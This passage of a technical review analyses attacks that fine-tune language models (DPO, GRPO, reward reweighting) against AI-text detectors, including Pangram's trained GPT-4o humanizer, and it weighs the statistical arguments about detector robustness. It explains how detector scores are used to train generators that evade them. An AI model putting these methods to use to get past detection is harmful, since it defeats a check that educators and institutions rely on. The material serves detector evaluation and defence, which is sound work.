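The first part doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models are identical, so the best generator is π*. Rafailov and colleagues give the full derivation and obtain DPO's loss from the same formula. They replace the rewards of two texts with the expression for r(y), and β log Z cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other because it is the same for both texts.

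The result is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) cites earlier versions in control theory and reinforcement learning, and notes that statistical physicists call π* a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the result as updating a belief on evidence, where the original model is the prior belief about what to write and the reward is the evidence.

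Suppose the original model could write only the four samples, each with a probability of 25%. At β = 0.2, the ideal generator would write the sample that scored 0.1 about 79% of the time, the one that scored 0.4 about 18% of the time, and the two worst about 4% of the time combined. In principle, a graded version of filtered fine-tuning that weights each of the original model's samples by exp(r/β) would produce the same result. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) sets out this connection.

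The formula is easiest to interpret when the reward is 1 for a text that passes and 0 for one that doesn't. If a share p of the original model's texts evade the detector, the ideal generator's evasion rate is

p × e^(1/β) / ( p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

Training multiplies the odds of evasion by e^(1/β). If 2% of the original texts evade the detector, the odds are 1 to 49. At β = 0.5, the factor is about 7.4 and the evasion rate rises to 13%. At β = 0.2, the factor is about 148 and the rate is 75%. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the rate is 99.8%, so a detector that catches 98% of a model's ordinary output could catch almost nothing after the attack.

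The ideal generator doesn't need any new kind of text to do this. The probability of every evading text rises by the same factor, so their relative frequencies don't change. As β approaches zero, the ideal generator approaches the original model with the flagged texts removed. But when β is exactly zero, as Korbak and colleagues explain, nothing preserves the original model's variety. A generator that wrote one evading text over and over would earn as much reward as any other.

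The change can also be small. A generator that writes only the 2% of texts that evade the detector, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence from the original model of log(1/0.02), or about 3.9. Over a text of 500 tokens, that is less than 0.01 per token, so the average word choice would hardly differ from that model's. This is one reason a text can evade a detector without reading any worse.

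### Amplifying what the model already writes

The attack raises the probability of texts that the original model already writes occasionally. A text with zero probability under π₀ also has zero probability under π*, whatever its reward. Language models give almost no text a probability of exactly zero, so in theory a small enough β could make even very rare texts common. In practice, these texts are hard to find. If one text in a million evades the detector, a training run with 250,000 samples has about a 22% chance of including at least one.

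*DeepSeekMath* found a similar pattern in maths. After reinforcement learning, the model's most frequent answer was correct more often, but the share of problems it solved in at least one of several attempts didn't increase. Training seems to have made correct answers more common on problems the model could already sometimes solve. This result comes from one model in 2024, and later training methods may do more.

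Scores can take a generator further than this suggests, because they reward partial progress. Suppose a text evades the detector only if it has three independent features, such as uneven sentence lengths, and the original model produces each feature in 10% of its texts. All three occur together in one text in 1,000, so training on verdicts alone would reward almost no texts. But if each feature lowers the score a little, training on the score can make each one more common separately. Once each appears in half of the texts, one text in eight has all three, which is often enough for the model to learn from the combination directly.

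The experiments in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* fit this picture fairly well. Its system, SHADE, used GRPO with a reward of 1 − D(y). Before training, 1 of 66 texts passed the surrogate detector as human. After training, 65 passed with a penalty of β = 0.05, and 53 passed with the stronger penalty of β = 0.10. These counts are based on up to ten tries per prompt, with the best try chosen by the detector's score. With one try, 39 of 66 passed at β = 0.05.

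SHADE also shows that real training may fall well short of the ideal. Some runs used LoRA, a method that needs less computing power and trains only a small set of added weights, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The detector, the reward and β = 0.05 were the same, but only 6 of the 66 texts passed. A low evasion rate can therefore reflect a limit of the training rather than a stronger detector.

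Values of β from different experiments are hard to compare, and they don't fit directly into the formula for π*. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, SHADE applies the penalty token by token, and DPO on ranked pairs weakens the penalty. Nicks and colleagues used values of β up to 5, which under the formula would raise a 2% evasion rate only to 2.4%.

*Humanizing the Machine* shows more generally that, as β falls, the ideal generator's average reward rises smoothly from the original model's level towards the highest possible one. If the average reward of human texts lies between those levels, some value of β makes the generator's average equal to it. The paper describes this as evading the detector, but equal averages don't guarantee evasion. Suppose every human text scores 0.2, while 80% of the generator's texts score 0 and 20% score 1. The averages are the same, yet the detector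 can still catch a fifth of the machine texts without flagging any human ones.

The same paper uses the reweighting to attack models that are too expensive to fine-tune. Training multiplies each text's probability by a factor that depends on its reward, and comparing a small model before and after training gives a rough estimate of that factor. The attack applies the same shift to a larger model's word probabilities as that model writes, without changing its weights. In tests on models including Llama3-70B, with a much smaller Llama as the fine-tuned model, the attack cut detectors' AUROC by 70.4% on average.

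### Training a model to be easier to detect

Reversing the reward makes a model's text easier to detect. Saito, Koike and colleagues (2026) did this with a method called PUPPET, described in *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized*. They intend it for companies that publish a language model and want to recognise its output. The usual tool is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice that can make the text worse.

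PUPPET draws five responses to each prompt and gives each a combined score for how machine-written it looks to the detector and how well it does the task. It then uses the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a DPO pair. In the main experiments, PUPPET fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with OpenAI's open-source classifier as the detector. On essays for the IELTS English test, fine-tuning raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.870 to 0.993 and its TPR at a 1% FPR from 10.5% to 84.5%. Another language model graded the essays on the test's nine-point scale, and their score also rose, from 6.77 to 7.19.

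The extra detectability survived paraphrasing by DIPPER. Averaged over three tasks, AUROC fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with up to 49.2 points for some of the watermarks. Saito and colleagues suggest that the model had learned features of structure and style that paraphrasing doesn't easily remove, though they didn't test this explanation. But DIPPER has no access to the detector's scores. Someone who downloaded the published model and could query the detector might be able to train the model to be less detectable.

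## Pangram's attack on its own detector

Masrour and colleagues presented the attack on their own detector in January 2025, at a workshop on detecting machine-generated content. Most of their paper is about commercial humanizers and how to build a detector that still works on humanized text. The attack, which they call a proof of concept, takes up about a page near the end.

### The detector

Masrour and colleagues built the detector from Mistral NeMo, an open language model with about 12 billion weights. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which uses less compute than full fine-tuning, and added a final layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token into a score. The detector processes at most 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 words, so the rest of a long essay doesn't affect its score.

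The human training texts date from before 2022 and include news, reviews, scientific papers and student essays. For each one, a language model wrote a text of about the same length on the same topic. For an essay, the researchers might ask the model for a good title for the human version, then for a new essay with that title. The models included several versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers later also used for the attack.

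Pangram also wanted its detector to catch AI text that had been rewritten by humanizers. It surveyed 19 of these tools and sorted them into three tiers by how readable and faithful their rewrites were, regardless of how well the rewrites evaded detection. The eight tools in the top tier include Grammarly, Quillbot, StealthGPT and DIPPER. Some tools in the bottom tier inserted invented citations, rows of question marks or incomprehensible sentences.

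The researchers added only top-tier rewrites to the training set. They ran both human and machine texts through the tools and kept the original labels, so a humanized human text still counted as human. This was meant to teach the detector to ignore the effects of humanizing and judge the original text. They collected no more text than a basic one-month subscription to each tool allowed. Humanized text therefore made up only 0.68% of the training data, so they sampled it 18 times as often.

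### The attack

For the attack, Masrour and colleagues split a collection of essays into a fine-tuning pool and a test pool. They took every top-tier rewrite in the fine-tuning pool that the detector had classified as human, paired it with its machine-written original, and trained GPT-4o on these pairs using OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

Pangram's researchers broadly followed Nicks and colleagues, but trained a humanizer instead of a model that writes evasive text from scratch, because they considered this closer to how real humanizers are made. It also matches how a student would use one, to disguise an essay that a chatbot has already written.

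For the test, GPT-4o wrote 2,000 new essays as counterparts to human essays in the second pool. The fine-tuned model rewrote all of them, and the detector scored the rewritten essays.

### What got through

At the default threshold of 0.5, the detector caught 93.2% of the 2,000 rewritten essays and missed about 136. At a threshold chosen to give a 5% false positive rate, it caught all 2,000. The table compares these results with those for ordinary humanizers, which Masrour and colleagues tested separately on machine-written academic essays.

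| Machine-written essays | Caught at threshold 0.5 | Missed per 2,000 | Caught at 5% FPR | Missed per 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not humanized | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Rewritten by ordinary humanizers | 97.47% | 51 | 98.26% | 35 |
| Rewritten by the trained humanizer | 93.2% | 136 | 100% | 0 |

The trained humanizer got almost three times as many essays past the default threshold of 0.5 as ordinary humanizers did, but none past the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate. At the default threshold, the detector wrongly flags about 3.4% of human essays, so the 5% threshold must be lower. All 136 of the trained humanizer's essays that passed the default threshold therefore scored between the two.

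The paper doesn't give the value of the lower threshold, but if it were 0.4, the trained humanizer's successes would all have scored between 0.4 and 0.5. Of the 51 ordinary rewrites that passed at 0.5, about 16 would have scored in that range and 35 below it. Ordinary humanizers succeeded less often, but when they did, they usually lowered the score further.

This also means that, if the human essays were comparable in both tests, all 2,000 essays scored higher than about 95% of human essays. The detector's AUROC under attack would then be at least 0.96, compared with 0.63 for OpenAI's older classifier in the attack by Nicks and colleagues.

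The filter accepted any rewrite that scored below 0.5, but if the accepted rewrites resembled the ordinary ones in the table, about two-thirds of them also scored below the lower threshold. In that case, most of the training examples did more than barely pass, and the fine-tuned model apparently failed to reproduce whatever had made the best ones work.

The comparison with ordinary humanizers is only approximate because the test texts differed. GPT-4o wrote all the essays for the trained humanizer, while the other test used texts from a range of language models. Some of the gap at the default threshold could therefore come from the choice of essays, but chance is unlikely to explain it. The margin of error on the 98.26% figure suggests a test set of roughly 750 texts. With 2,000 texts in the other set, the gap of 4.3 percentage points is about five times the expected sampling error.

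Masrour and colleagues also measured fluency by showing GPT-4o an essay before and after rewriting and asking which version was more fluent and coherent. GPT-4o chose the trained humanizer's version over the original 14.13% of the time. The average was 26.0% for top-tier commercial tools, 14.67% for the middle tier and 2.67% for the bottom tier.

The model learned only from rewrites by top-tier tools but wrote like a middle-tier one. The filter may be partly responsible. Pangram (2025) has since reported that its detector is more likely to catch fluent humanized text than less fluent text, which suggests that the rewrites that passed the filter were worse than those tools' usual output. The 14.13% describes the trained humanizer's output in general, and the 136 essays that evaded the detector could be better or worse.

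### Why the detector held up

Masrour and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the humanizer's underlying language model leaves patterns in the text that fine-tuning can't erase. The scores are consistent with this, since even the essays that passed were scored as more machine-written than most human essays. But the paper has no experiment that isolates such patterns, and a single attack can't show that they are impossible to erase.

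Later work at Pangram gives the idea some indirect support. In *Seeing in Pangram Space*, Masrour and colleagues recorded the internal activations of Pangram 3.3.2 as it processed texts from six families of language models, such as Claude, Gemini and Llama. A simple classifier trained on these activations identified the right family up to 91% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. Pangram 3.3.2 had never received labels for the source model, so the differences between families must be clear enough for it to pick up while learning to separate human from machine text.

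However, that experiment used texts that had not gone through a humanizer, so it doesn't show that the patterns survive rewriting. A detector also may not need these patterns, since version 3.2 separated human from machine text better than 3.1 in Pangram's internal evaluations, even though the families were harder to tell apart in 3.2.

The other explanation is that the detector learned from its humanized training examples to generalise across humanizers. The evidence is a comparison with a baseline trained without humanized text. With the false positive rate fixed at 5%, the baseline caught 95.74% of ordinary humanized essays and the final detector caught 98.26%. The gap is much larger at the default threshold, where the baseline caught 73.07% and the final detector 97.47%, but the final detector also flagged far more human essays at that threshold.

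Training on humanized examples clearly helped the detector against ordinary humanizers. Masrour and colleagues report the trained humanizer's attack only on the final detector, so we don't know whether the examples helped there. The baseline could also have caught most or all of the 2,000 essays at a 5% false positive rate. It caught nearly 96% of ordinary humanized essays without training on any, so much of the robustness probably comes from something other than the humanized examples.

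### What the attack left out

The paper doesn't give the number of pairs GPT-4o trained on. There may have been few, because fewer rewrites get past a better detector. If the detector missed 2.53% of rewrites, as it did in the test of ordinary humanizers, the researchers would have needed 10,000 rewrites to get about 250 pairs, a small fraction of what Nicks and colleagues used.

The pairs also came from the eight tools whose output the detector had trained on. They were the cases it still got wrong after that training, and the attack imitated them. An attacker could use a new humanizer that the detector's developers had never tried.

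The choice of GPT-4o favoured the detector, which had trained on plenty of GPT-4o text. In the test, GPT-4o wrote the original essays and was also the base for the humanizer. If the first explanation is right and a language model's own patterns give humanized text away, GPT-4o was one of the easier models to catch. An attack based on a model missing from the detector's training data would also have tested that explanation.

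The attack also stopped after one round, so the humanizer never learned from its own rewrites' scores. The researchers could easily have run a second round by adding the 136 successful essays to the training pairs, fine-tuning again and repeating the test. At a pass rate of 6.8%, every 10,000 new essays would have produced about 680 more examples, all in a style the model could already write in.

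The experiment had no control to show what the detector's verdicts contributed. The researchers could have fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4o on the same number of top-tier rewrites, chosen at random instead of by the detector. If 6.8% of that model's essays had also passed, choosing examples with the detector would have added nothing, and the attack would have amounted to an ordinary new humanizer. Wang and colleagues did make this kind of comparison, between their trained paraphraser and plain paraphrasing.

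Perhaps the most important omission for users is a result at a low false positive rate. Turnitin's detector is widely used in universities. A vice-president of the company says in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* that Turnitin tests to keep false positives under 1% and accepts missing some machine text in return.

The detector in *DAMAGE* would need a threshold above 0.5 to reach a 1% FPR. At that threshold it would have caught at most 93.2% of the trained humanizer's essays, but the published results don't show how much lower the figure might be. Its perfect score at a 5% FPR doesn't help estimate this, because the essays that evaded detection all scored just below the default threshold, and others may have scored just above it.

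Pangram's commercial detector has a much lower FPR. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the model card for the version released that May, reports an FPR of 0.02% on 62,971 pieces of English academic writing, or about 13 false flags, compared with more than 2,100 at 3.4%. The product may have differed from the research detector even at the time of the attack. Pangram's announcement of the *DAMAGE* work listed its "current model" as catching 93.66% of humanized text, while the paper gave 97.47%, although the figures for the baseline and for other companies' detectors were the same.

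### Later tests by detector companies

Pangram, GPTZero and Turnitin have all said more about humanizers since then, but none appears to have published another attack that trains a generator against its own detector.

On August 27, 2025, Pangram published its detector's results on 20 humanizers and paraphrasers. Accuracy ranged from 90.3% on Undetectable AI to 100% on ten of the tools. Pangram gave no sample sizes or false positive rate for this test. It said it didn't release several internal models that caught nearly all humanized text because they also flagged more human writing. It also said that most of the humanized text its detector misses is garbled enough for a reader to notice. That doesn't fit the trained humanizer in *DAMAGE* especially well, since its output was about as fluent as that of a middle-tier tool.

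On the same day, Turnitin (2025) announced a feature for detecting text modified by humanizers, tools that students use to disguise machine writing. It presented the feature as a way to keep up with these tools, which had spread over the previous two years.

GPTZero has described a broader programme. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, a paper from February, confirm that the company's detector is now a trained neural classifier and set out four levels of attack against it:

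- prompts that ask a language model to paraphrase, sometimes alternating with translation through up to four languages
- paraphrasing models such as DIPPER, which at first often got past the detector
- commercial humanizers
- a "white-box" attack that uses the detector's own weights

The white-box attack calculates gradients through the detector to find the words that most affect its verdict. A small language model then suggests replacements, and the attack rejects changes that would raise the text's perplexity too much. The attack uses gradients only to choose which words to change, so it doesn't have to pass them through discrete words. It works on one text at a time and trains no generator, so it isn't a self-attack in the sense used here, but it exploits GPTZero's full access to its own model.

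GPTZero trained its detector on the altered texts from all four levels. Adam and colleagues don't report how many white-box texts evaded the detector before or after that training. Instead, they give one combined result for 1,000 machine-written texts altered by paraphrasing methods and nine commercial humanizers. GPTZero caught 93.5%, Originality.ai 57.3% and Pangram 3.1 49.7%, each at its default settings.

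GPTZero had an advantage in this test because it had trained on output from the same nine humanizers. Pangram had a similar advantage in *DAMAGE*, where Masrour and colleagues found that GPTZero caught only 34.53% of humanized essays at its default threshold. Each company's detector caught well over 90% of the humanized text in that company's own test, while the competitor's detector caught half or less. A high score on humanized text is therefore hard to interpret unless we know who chose the humanizers and which of them the detector had trained on.

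Pangram's later figures suggest that the low result GPTZero reported for it was not due to the test alone. When Pangram released version 3.3 in May 2026, it said this version caught twice as many commercially humanized texts as version 3.2. Taken literally, this means that 3.2 caught at most half of the texts in that evaluation, far below the 90% or more that Pangram had reported in August 2025. The newer evaluation may have used harder texts. Pangram had written in its post on version 3.2 that a wider variety of humanizers had recently come onto the market. In the same post, it mentioned internal red teaming, meaning attempts to make its own detector fail, but this was part of checking that the detector worked on text from Claude Opus 4.6.

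Pangram also reported a threefold improvement for version 3.3 on an internal set of adversarial texts. A language model wrote these texts under instructions to evade detection, so they test the detector against prompting rather than against a generator trained on its scores.

In the *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, dated July 29, 2026, Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues say that version 4 is more robust to adversarial attacks than version 3. The Decoder reported that version 4 catches 98.83% of machine text from 13 common humanizers.

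Pangram's results were less favourable but still fairly good in an outside test in October. *IdeaLens* (2026), which introduces a detector of machine-generated ideas, compared detection rates before and after humanizing or other attacks in seven evaluations. Pangram 4's rate fell by 4.9 percentage points on average. The drop was larger in one evaluation, where it caught 78.5% of 200 humanized documents, compared with 98.1% of the unaltered ones. The small detector that Pangram has released publicly caught 89.8% of the unaltered documents in that evaluation and none of the humanized ones.

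## The arguments from an attack's result to a claim about robustness

Pangram and a Stanford group ran similar attacks but drew opposite conclusions. Pangram's detector still caught 93.2% of the trained humanizer's essays, and Masrour and colleagues at Pangram described the detector as fairly robust. At Stanford, Nicks and colleagues brought the AUROC of nearly every detector they attacked down to 0.63 or lower, and advised educators and policymakers not to rely on current detectors. Both conclusions go beyond the experiments, so they depend on premises that the experiments didn't test.

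### From "the detector survived" to "the detector is robust"

In full, the argument is:

- The detector caught most of the attacker's text.
- The attack was as strong as a real adversary's would be.
- The threshold in the test is the one in use.
- Attacks that nobody tried would do no better.
- The detector and its adversaries stay as they were.
- Therefore, the detector is robust.

The premise about strength concerns how much effort went into the attack. A detector that catches the output of a humanizer trained on 250 examples might miss the output of one trained on 30,000. How much effort a test requires depends on the adversary, since a company that sells a humanizer can spend far more on evading the detector than a student can.

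The threshold matters because any detector can catch the text an attack produces if its threshold is low enough. When Masrour and colleagues tested RADAR at its default threshold, it caught 79% of humanized essays, while GPTZero caught 35%. But RADAR also flagged 52% of human essays. With the false positive rate fixed at 5%, RADAR caught 5% of the humanized essays, which is no better than flagging essays at random.

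A badly placed threshold can also make a detector look weaker than it is. In *Detecting the Machine*, one small classifier caught 99.5% of texts at a threshold of 0.5 before heavy rewriting and 67.5% after, but its AUROC fell by only 0.133. Most of the rewritten texts' scores had moved towards the middle of the scale but stayed apart from those of the human texts, so a lower threshold would probably have caught many more of them.

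Attacks left out of a test can succeed far more often than the ones in it. Nasr and colleagues studied two defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a search that adapted its attacks to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

The last premise limits how long any result holds. Pangram has replaced the detector from *DAMAGE* several times, and people now write with language models that didn't exist when Masrour and colleagues ran their attack. A newer version could do better or worse against the same humanizer, and nobody can tell which from the old figure.

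In the abstract of *DAMAGE*, Masrour and colleagues conclude that the detector can "remain robust to this attack". This narrower claim needs fewer premises because it does little more than restate the result. Later in the paper, they write that the detector generalises across humanizers, "even adversarial ones". They had tested only one adversarial humanizer, so the plural claim depends on the premise about untried attacks.

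### From "the attack succeeded" to "detection cannot be relied on"

The opposite argument has as many steps:

- The attacker's text got past the detector.
- The detector had worked well on such text before the attack.
- The evading text is still usable.
- Other detectors share the weakness.
- Retraining doesn't repair it.
- Therefore, people cannot rely on detection.

Nicks and colleagues' results for four commercial detectors show why the starting point matters. Each row gives a detector's AUROC on text from the original Llama-2 and on text from a version trained against that detector.

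| Detector | AUROC before the attack | AUROC after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Sapling | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GPTZero | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Winston AI | 0.53 | 0.20 |

Before the attack, only Originality.ai worked well on this text, which consisted of short continuations of web pages rather than a chatbot's essays. Its fall from 0.99 to 0.62 is good evidence for the argument. GPTZero was already close to guessing before the attack, so its 0.57 reflects its performance on this kind of text in 2023, not its resistance to attack.

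The text has to be usable because evasion alone is easy. A generator could get past any good detector by copying out a chapter of Jane Austen.

The argument needs the premises about other detectors and about retraining because its conclusion is about detection in general. If the attack beats only one product, a university can switch to another or run two. If the developer can train on the texts that evaded detection and catch similar ones a week later, the attack worked for only a week. The weakness lasts only if attackers can repeat the attack on the retrained detector at a price they are willing to pay.

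The conclusion also assumes that someone is trying to evade the detector. A researcher estimating how much of the press is machine-written may be studying mostly journalists who never thought about detectors, in which case a successful attack matters much less.

Evasion makes a flag less informative, even though it doesn't raise the FPR. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, the detector made 90 correct flags and 9 false ones. If humanizers cut the TPR from 90% to 10%, it would make 10 correct flags and the same 9 false ones, so almost half of the accused students would be innocent.

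### Why a success proves more than a failure

One successful attack proves that a detector has a weakness, but a detector that withstands one attack may still fail against another. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, applies the same point to computer security in general. People can observe that a system is insecure, because they can watch someone break in, but no observation establishes that a system is secure. Herley then draws a less familiar consequence, which is that warnings of insecurity can be impossible to refute. If someone claims that an attacker will guess a six-character password, years without a break-in don't disprove it, because the break-in may still be to come. (Herley had used such a password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident.)

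Pessimists about detection can make the same kind of claim. "Someone will beat this detector eventually" can't be refuted, so the detector's survival of another attack doesn't count against it. Both sides can avoid the problem by specifying an attacker, a budget, a threshold and a minimum text quality, which Carlini and colleagues together call a threat model. For example, a developer might claim that nobody with 10,000 queries can get more than 10% of readable essays past version 4 of a detector at its default threshold. One successful attack could refute this claim, and each serious attempt that fails makes it more believable.

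How much a failed attack supports a claim of robustness depends on how likely the attack was to find a weakness if one existed. Suppose that, before any test, we think there is a 90% chance that some affordable attack beats the detector. If an attack that would find such a weakness nine times in ten fails, the chance falls to 47%. If the attack would have found it only two times in ten, the chance falls only to 88%.

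The asymmetry also applies to evasion rates. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's vulnerability to an attacker who picks the best available attack for each input. For a text detector, this becomes

best evasion rate = average over texts of [ 1 if any available attack gets the text past the detector, otherwise 0 ]

Suppose an attacker has three humanizers and 100 essays. The first humanizer gets 6 essays past the detector, the second gets 5 different ones past it, and the third gets none. An attacker who picks a humanizer at random for each essay succeeds 3.7% of the time on average, and one who always uses the best humanizer succeeds 6% of the time. An attacker who tries all three on each essay and keeps whichever version passes succeeds 11% of the time, which is the most that any mix of the three can achieve.

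The best attacker could therefore achieve at least the measured evasion rate. Pangram's trained humanizer got 6.8% of essays past the default threshold with one attempt each. If every attempt had the same independent chance, ten attempts per essay would get about half of them past. The real figure would probably be lower, because some essays are harder to disguise than others. The attacker would also need to see the detector's results to know when to stop.

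### Confidence intervals and the single attacker

The 93.2% comes from a sample of 2,000 essays, and another 2,000 would have given a slightly different figure. The usual margin of error at the 95% level is

1.96 × √( 0.932 × 0.068 / 2,000 ) ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 percentage points. A slightly more accurate method, the Wilson interval, puts the true rate between about 92.0% and 94.2%. If researchers repeated the test many times with new essays from the same source, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate.

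The formula breaks down when the detector misses nothing, as happened at the threshold with a 5% FPR. It then gives a margin of zero, as if 2,000 essays could prove that the detector never misses. A better approach is to look for the miss rate *m* at which a clean result would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − *m*)^2,000 = 0.05

This gives *m* ≈ 0.15%, so a miss rate above that is unlikely. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of texts.

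Both calculations assume the essays are independent. If many of them answer the same assignment, they resemble each other, and the real uncertainty is larger. The 0.15% figure also treats the threshold as fixed, although the developers had to estimate the threshold for a 5% FPR from a sample of human essays.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment tested only one attacker. All 2,000 essays went through one humanizer, which came from one fine-tuning run on one set of examples. Running two million essays through it would narrow the interval to almost nothing, but the interval would still apply only to that humanizer.

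Testing more attackers would help, but only slowly. By the same arithmetic, if ten attackers drawn at random from all possible attackers had failed, up to about 26% of the rest might still succeed. Around 300 would have to fail to bring that figure below 1%.

Even that would assume that attack methods are drawn at random, but real attackers choose theirs. Suppose one humanizer design in 50 beats a detector. Someone who picked a design at random would succeed 2% of the time. But once a company sells the design that works, most attacks on the detector may soon use it. A confidence interval doesn't account for this shift, because it describes draws from a fixed source, and attackers move towards methods the detector misses.

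### The total-variation limit

Some researchers have tried to settle the question for all detectors at once. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any detector can do, however clever its design. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing. If h(s) is the probability that a person writes the text s, and m(s) is the probability that the model writes it, then

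TV = ½ × Σ |m(s) − h(s)|

where the sum covers all possible texts. TV is 0 when the person and the model write every text equally often, and 1 when neither ever writes anything the other might write. The limit is

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

At TV = 0.5, this gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875.

An example with only three possible texts reaches this limit exactly. A person writes text A half the time and text B half the time, and a model writes B half the time and C half the time. The probabilities differ by 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and TV is half the sum, or 0.5. A detector can be certain who wrote A and C, but can only guess about B. If we draw one machine text and one human text, the machine text gets the higher score three-quarters of the time. In the remaining quarter, both texts are B and the detector has to guess, so the AUROC is 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875.

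The general proof starts from the set of texts that a detector flags at a given threshold. TV is also the largest difference between the two sources' chances of producing a text from any one set, so the TPR can exceed the FPR by at most TV. AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. The highest curve allowed starts at TPR = TV when the FPR is zero, rises in a straight line until the TPR reaches 1, and stays there, so the AUROC can be at most ½ + TV − TV²/2.

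The same inequality limits the TPR at a low FPR, where the restriction is much tighter:

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a detector can catch at most 90% of machine text at a 1% false positive rate, even when human and machine writing overlap by only 11%.

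The limit is a theorem, but the pessimistic conclusion also depends on TV being small. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as language models improve, and they acknowledge that this is hard to check because nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts. As evidence, they report that larger networks came closer to the source they imitated in an artificial language where TV could be calculated exactly. For real text, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared the sequences of groups in web pages with those in GPT-2's output. The estimated TV was smaller for larger versions of GPT-2.

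This is fairly weak evidence about current chatbots. Merging tokens into groups can hide differences between two sources but can't create any, so the true TV may have been close to 1 for every version of GPT-2. GPT-2 was also trained only to imitate web text, whereas companies train chatbots further to give answers that people like, which can make the chatbots' writing less like ordinary human prose. Pangram made no errors in Epoch AI's 2026 test, so by the inequality above, TV must have been close to 1 for those undisguised passages.

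### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector often has more than one text to work with. Their example is a Twitter account that may belong to a person or a bot. Each post may reveal very little, but someone investigating the account can collect hundreds.

Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of a bot's posts and 50% of a person's. Flagging every post that contains it gives a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 50%, which is nearly useless. Out of 100 posts, the bot uses the phrase in about 60 and the person in about 50, so a cut-off at 55 misclassifies the account about one time in six. With 1,000 posts and a cut-off at 550, this happens less than one time in 1,000.

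Chakraborty and colleagues prove a general version. If TV for a single text is above zero, the TV for a collection of independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows. The number of texts needed to reach an AUROC of *a* grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log( 1/(1 − *a*) )

Halving TV means that a detector needs four times as many texts. Raising the target from 0.9 to 0.99 only doubles the number.

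In tests on machine-written versions of news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, a simple classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.73 when given one text and 0.97 when given two from the same source. Paraphrasing reduced the performance of OpenAI's classifier by about 15%, but that classifier still did better on longer passages than on shorter ones.

Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* that the two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as machine writing gets closer to human writing, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence it takes to detect any remaining difference. Both results apply to the best possible detector, which uses the exact probability that each source would produce a given text.

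### Applying the theory to a particular detector

Neither result gives a value of TV for a real detector's task, and each pairing of a writer with a generator has its own TV. Schnell points out that a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist working in a second language write very differently. A language model's output also changes with its version, prompt and fine-tuning. A detector for general use has to work on every pairing, including those nobody has tested.

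*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes that developers can at least learn about machine-written text by querying AI systems for as much of it as they like. But they can't query a private generator that an attacker has trained. A self-attack is worth running because it gives the developer samples from one such generator, but an attacker may build a different one.

Test results put a minimum on the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text, because TV is at least the detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (FPR). Pangram's detector caught all of the trained humanizer's essays at a 5% FPR, so TV between those essays and comparable human ones was probably at least about 0.95. The theoretical limit on detection was therefore no obstacle to catching that humanizer, though it may be an obstacle to catching a better one.

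A beaten detector, on the other hand, doesn't show that TV is small. After the attack by Nicks and colleagues, Winston AI's AUROC was 0.20, meaning that it rated the trained generator's text as more human than real human text 80% of the time. Anyone who knew this could reverse the scores and get an AUROC of 0.80 on that generator, which is possible only if TV is at least 0.37. The attack had exploited Winston AI's mistakes without making Llama's writing indistinguishable from a person's.

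The multi-text result is just as hard to apply, because it assumes the texts are independent samples from one source. Chakraborty and colleagues extend it to texts that depend on each other, which generally requires more texts. But an attacker can also choose which texts the detector receives.

Suppose a student puts five essays through Pangram's trained humanizer and hands them in without checking them against the detector. If the detector independently has a 93.2% chance of catching each one, the chance that all five pass is about one in 700,000. If the student can query the detector first and keeps rewriting each essay until it passes, all five pass. A different detector might find a pattern across the five, but a teacher who relies on the same detector won't gain anything by collecting more essays from this student.

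## Whether the attack was strong enough

An attack's chance of finding a weakness depends on how often the attacker queries the detector, which model the attacker starts with, how much of that model can change, how many rounds of training it gets, and whether it learns from its own texts. Researchers have varied all of these, but seldom one at a time.

### Early attacks and where the detectors started

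Nicks and colleagues set the pattern for later attacks by training Llama-2-7B with DPO on pairs of its own continuations, each about 120 tokens long. For each detector, they trained generators with β set to 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and picked the most evasive one whose perplexity on human web text had risen by no more than 1. This limit ruled out generators that had become much worse at predicting ordinary writing. One generator lowered the AUROC of OpenAI's RoBERTa-large classifier from 0.84 to 0.63 and had a perplexity of 9.0, slightly above the original model's 8.7.

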